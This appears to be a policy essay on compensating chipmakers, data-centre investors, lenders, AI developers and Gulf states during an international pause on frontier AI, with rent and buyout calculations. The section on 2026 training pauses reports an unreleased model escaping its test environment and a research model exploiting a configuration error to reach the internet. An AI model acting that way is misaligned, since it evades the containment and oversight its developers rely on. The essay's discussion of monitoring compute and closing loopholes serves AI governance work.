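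There are stronger arguments for keeping production. If the established exporters closed their factories, a country outside the agreement could build its own industry with little competition. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes a similar argument about China, saying that limits on sales will push rivals to develop their own machines faster. ASML would profit if governments believed him, but China has been spending heavily on chipmaking machines, and the controls give its factories a reason to buy local ones. Inspectors would also know much less about the new industry's output, whereas a few large, well-known factories are fairly easy to watch.

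Under an agreement like *AI 2040*'s Plan A, which allows supervised progress, more computing power could make AI safer. Developers could use training methods that are less efficient but easier to monitor. They could also improve models by using more chips rather than better methods, which a secret project could copy much more easily. This argument doesn't apply to a strict pause, which forbids more capable models however developers produce them. To limit the risk from the extra chips if the agreement collapses, Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. The owners could not easily defend them there, but could destroy them before the other side took them over.

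A more modest option is to pay factories to make something else. Memory makers have moved production lines to high-bandwidth memory, which takes up far more factory capacity than the same amount of ordinary memory. During a pause they could move some of it back, and governments could guarantee a minimum price for ordinary memory for a few years while the market absorbed the extra supply. Phone and computer makers would welcome that supply. Korean memory makers would probably earn less per chip than in 2026, so they might still want some cash. They could switch the lines back if the pause ended. ASML and TSMC have fewer alternatives, because much of the demand for their most advanced products now comes from AI.

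## What investors in AI data centres would accept

A chipmaker can cut production during a pause, but a data centre's investors have already spent most of their money. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to fail?* (2026) likens the way they recover it to power-plant financing. Investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own one project. It borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to a customer. Lenders prefer take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity. The rent has to cover electricity, staff and loan payments. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, says a typical five-year contract can repay the debt on a cluster.

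When the contract ends, the owner can rent the chips to another customer or sell them. Their residual value at that point is much harder to predict. CoreWeave has rented out some A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, until 2029, but it signed that contract during a shortage. A pause would probably hurt residual value first, because existing customers would keep paying rent unless they became insolvent or their contracts released them when a government banned the work.

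### Who guarantees the resale value

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a blog post based on regulatory filings, reports that Nvidia agreed on 17 August 2026 to guarantee the residual value of nine buildings there, up to a total of $105 billion. Each guarantee starts only when its building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to start no earlier than the end of January 2028. Nvidia then makes its main payment only if the tenant defaults and doesn't fix the default by the lease's deadlines, and only after Nvidia has checked the claim. The landlord can sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments.

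None of these guarantees would be in force if a pause began in 2027. If it began later, governments might compensate a building's new owner while the previous owner collected from Nvidia for the same default. Governments would therefore need to read the contracts before deciding whom to pay.

A week before the much smaller Ohio deal, Nvidia announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion for customers who want its chips, according to Apollo (2026), one of the six. Outside investors would supply most of the money, which limits Nvidia's risk (Roytburg, 2026). The National's *Nvidia turns to Wall Street giants to raise $500bn for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that special-purpose vehicles would issue debt with the chips as collateral, perhaps tens of billions of dollars at a time. They would then lease the computing to Nvidia's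 customers, and Nvidia might guarantee up to 25% of a project.

By late November the six firms had not completed a deal. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, says that the memorandum was a few pages long and committed the firms to nothing, and that lenders wanted a guarantee of more than 25%. They had seen better terms in June, when the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed the residual value of about 85% of a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic. That protected roughly $30 billion, whereas Nvidia's maximum of 25% would have protected less than $9 billion. Lenders can bargain hard because, as Converge Digest's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform* points out, a shortage of capital has become an obstacle to building the largest clusters.

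This bargaining is decent evidence of what lenders would accept in a pause. They want a solvent party to guarantee that the chips will keep some value, and a government could do that. The guarantee would cost nothing at first. But unlike a chipmaker, which can hope that its customers default one at a time, the government might have to pay many claims at once, because a pause could lower the resale value of nearly every cluster in the same month.

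Investors in unfinished sites have less to lose. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt American data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and that opening a year late costs it about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. The estimate for a late opening assumes that customers are still waiting when the site opens, so it fits a short pause much better than a long one. Builders usually install the most expensive part, the chips, last. Governments could therefore settle many of these investors' claims by paying for construction so far and for any chip orders the owner cannot cancel.

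### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and had moved resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

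OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company had also stopped using its frontier models internally, so this pause went further than a ban on training would.

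Neither company appears to have published how many chips it left idle or what it earned in those weeks. The pauses hardly affected the wider market. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 21% in the quarter to 25 October, which included both of OpenAI's pauses, though buyers had placed many of those orders long before. Rents are better evidence of demand. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Rents for a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, had risen more than 60% since its introduction.

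Investors had little reason to worry about an 11-day pause. Customers with take-or-pay contracts still owed rent, other developers still wanted chips, and everyone expected OpenAI to resume soon. A general pause lasting years would also remove other developers' demand for training chips. It would change what a buyer would offer for a used cluster in 2030, and a short pause at one company provides almost no evidence about that price.

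### Switching training chips to inference

Under MIRI's draft treaty, data centres would be monitored but remain privately owned. The commentary from If Anyone Builds It says that their owners could use them for work unrelated to AI or for permitted AI work, such as running old models. Chips that nobody could use safely would have to stay switched off. The draft doesn't guarantee that enough customers would want to run old models.

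AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a more detailed plan for the chips that training would have used. It makes tentative proposals for American regulation that could later become international. The simplest is a temporary pause in which AI companies may use their computing power only to answer outside customers' requests, leaving any that customers don't want idle.

An alternative would slow development without stopping it. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and could use the remaining 5% to make models more capable. They would have to publish their safety results and most of the code, so a company that secretly used safety research to improve its models would also help its competitors. The computing power used for safety research would earn no rent unless someone paid for it, and governments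 could do so as compensation.

The proposal describes a loophole in counting chips this way. An outside company could rent a model, use it to produce training data and send the data back to the developer. Developers would therefore have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' requests. They could still stockpile data before the pause, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. Users would welcome the lower running costs, but each chip could then serve more people, and investors already worry about having too many chips.

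### What 100,000 chips would earn

Investors' losses depend mostly on how far rents fall when training chips enter the inference market. According to NVIDIA's blog, the median price of renting an H100 on demand was $2.70 an hour in June 2026, up from about $2.00 the previous October. NVIDIA has an interest in making its chips look like a good investment, but the renewals reported in Observer suggest rents have not fallen since.

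Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and rents them out 80% of the time, or about 700 million chip-hours a year. It earns $1.89 billion at $2.70 per chip-hour. It spends $300 million on electricity, staff and repairs, and owes its lenders $800 million that year, which leaves $790 million for shareholders.

Suppose that training had been using a third of the world's AI chips. If all of those chips switch to inference, the supply of computing for inference grows by half. If a 1% fall in price makes people use *e*% more computing, the new price is 2.70 × 1.5^(−1/*e*).

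| Extra use when the price falls 1% | Price per hour | Yearly rent | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $2.70 | $1.89 billion | $790 million |
| 2% | $2.20 | $1.54 billion | $440 million |
| 1% | $1.80 | $1.26 billion | $160 million |
| 0.5% | $1.20 | $0.84 billion | −$260 million |

Recent experience favours the milder cases. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May, yet chip rents rose because people used AI so much more. But models also improved in those months, which gave people new reasons to use them. Demand for a fixed set of models would probably respond less to lower prices, at least after the first few years.

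### A top-up, a guaranteed purchase or a buyout

Suppose the price falls to $1.80 an hour and the chips have four good years left. Governments could pay the owner the missing $0.90 for each hour, buy all the computing time at the old price, or buy the whole data centre for what it was worth before the pause. The table gives the value today of four years of payments, counting money a year from now as worth about 9% less.

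| Form of payment | Governments pay | They can get back in rent | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash top-up | $2.0 billion | Nothing | $2.0 billion |
| Guaranteed purchase of computing time | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Full buyout | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion, after running costs | $2.0 billion |

The net cost is the same because the pause destroys the same amount of value however governments pay for it. In practice, governments would struggle to rent out computing time as well as the owner does, which favours the top-up. If they gave the time to hospitals or developing countries, they would collect no rent, and the net cost would depend on whether the recipients valued the time at $1.80 an hour.

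The government should base the top-up on the average market price, not on what each owner charges. Otherwise an owner could rent its chips to a friendly company for almost nothing and bill the government for the difference. The government can easily stop a top-up when the pause ends or if the owner breaks the rules. A top-up doesn't suit an agreement that requires the chips to be switched off, because the owner would lose all its income and need close to $5 billion whatever form the payment took.

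A guaranteed purchase gives the owner a steady income and lets governments decide what runs on the chips. Governments would lose money if rents fell further, but would gain if rents recovered. A buyout carries the same risk for governments and gives them full control of the hardware. It is the best choice if they want to dismantle a cluster, but it is expensive if they only want to prevent its use for training.

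The buyout price in this example is generous because it assumes that H100s would have kept earning $2.70 an hour for another four years, although chips normally earn less as they age. At mid-2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would have cost around $3.1 billion, excluding the building. Governments could reasonably base their offer on what the owner spent, with a deduction for wear, and refuse to pay for the rise in rents that a shortage caused in 2026.

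Governments could also wait for owners to go bankrupt. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, suggests that after a collapse in AI investment, American public bodies should buy stranded data centres at a deep discount and turn them into a public cloud. He opposes bailouts for AI companies and their financiers, and wants the public to receive something, such as shares, in return for any relief. This seems sensible after an ordinary crash, when investors have misjudged the market. In a pause, however, the government would be buying cheaply from owners it had helped bankrupt, and investors would call that confiscation. Many of the losers would also be ordinary savers, because private lenders invest money from pension funds and life insurers.

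### Lenders, cloud companies and AI developers

Lenders would be the cheapest investors to satisfy. In the example, the owner can cover its running costs and debt payments as long as rents stay above about $1.57 an hour, so lenders would lose nothing if rents fell to $1.80. If governments guaranteed a minimum rent of $1.57 and rents fell to $1.20, the guarantee would cost them about $260 million a year. Restoring shareholders' profits as well would cost over $1 billion.

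Cloud companies would mostly want customers. Google and Microsoft have other profitable businesses and could move many of their chips to their own products, so they could wait for demand to grow. CoreWeave would find waiting harder. In the second quarter of 2026 it paid $640 million in interest on revenue of $2.6 billion, and made a net loss of $626 million. A guaranteed purchase would help such a company more than a promise of cash in two years, because it could show the contract to its lenders immediately.

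AI developers are much harder to compensate because so much of their value depends on models that don't exist yet. If investors value a developer at 100, perhaps 30 of that comes from expected profits on its present models and 70 from future ones. A cash payment of 70 would be enormous, and nobody could check the figure. Some of the loss would be offset, because the developer would save the cost of training and no competitor could overtake it with a better model. But it would still owe rent on the capacity it had reserved for training, and OpenAI forecast in early 2026, in figures Ramzanali cites, that it would spend more cash than it earned until 2030.

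Governments might therefore help a developer most by taking over its surplus rental contracts. This would cover a cost that the developer can document. It would also protect the landlord and its lenders, who would otherwise have claims of their own. Shareholders who had bet on superintelligence would still lose most of that bet.

### What the Gulf states wanted

Some investors already have plenty of money. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia invest state savings through sovereign wealth funds, and their recent agreements with the United States suggest that they value access to chips more than extra cash.

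In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. Under preliminary terms reported by news agencies, the Emirates could import 500,000 chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. American officials then took months to issue licences. In November 2025 they allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting rules.

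In this bargain, the Gulf states paid the United States and got permission to buy. They have also sought influence. Outlook Business' *Nvidia, Wall Street Giants Join Forces To Unlock $500 Bn For AI* reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia in a partnership to finance data centres. MGX has also bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. In a pause, a government like those in the Gulf might accept licences for monitored inference chips, a regional data centre serving its neighbours, or a vote on how the agreement is run.

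Profit may still have been one reason Gulf governments made the agreements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the Emirates first of ten countries for returns on a data centre, mainly because companies can build there quickly, so a licence to import chips was also an opportunity to make money. The war in Iran has made those returns less certain. In their scenario of a prolonged war, with building delays and expensive insurance, the Emirates fall to sixth, with returns about 7.8% below those in the United States. A pause that lowered rents would weaken the financial motive further. If the Emirates still asked for chips, they would presumably want them for independence and status, and cash would be a poor substitute.

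### Idle clusters, resold chips and reinvested cash

An owner who is paid to leave a cluster idle could still use it for training. At the training speed assumed in the commentary on MIRI's draft, 100,000 H100s would exceed the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about two months. Paying for inference instead wouldn't remove this risk, because the owner could switch the chips back to training. If governments expect a pause to last many years, they should consider buying some of the largest clusters and storing the processors away from the servers. This would be slow to reverse, which is a drawback if the pause ends early.

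Bought-out chips could also return to the market. A finance ministry that had spent $5 billion would be tempted to recover some of it by selling the hardware. Lenders could be a bigger problem, since they can normally seize and sell the collateral when a borrower defaults. Investors like AI chips as collateral partly because other companies can easily use them, but so could a secret training project. The agreement should therefore allow lenders to sell seized chips only to registered, monitored sites. This would slightly lower the chips' resale value, and governments might have to compensate lenders for that too.

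Recipients could spend the cash on new computing outside the agreement. At mid-2025 prices, the $5 billion from the buyout would buy 160,000 H100s, more than the owner gave up, though the owner would also need somewhere to put them. Governments could forbid recipients to invest in AI computing in non-member countries during the pause, much as companies that took American chip subsidies agreed to limit their expansion in China. If the ban covered only the compensation, a sovereign fund with hundreds of billions of dollars could invest other money instead, so the ban would have to cover everything the fund owns. A government that disliked such a broad restriction might prefer compensation in monitored computing.
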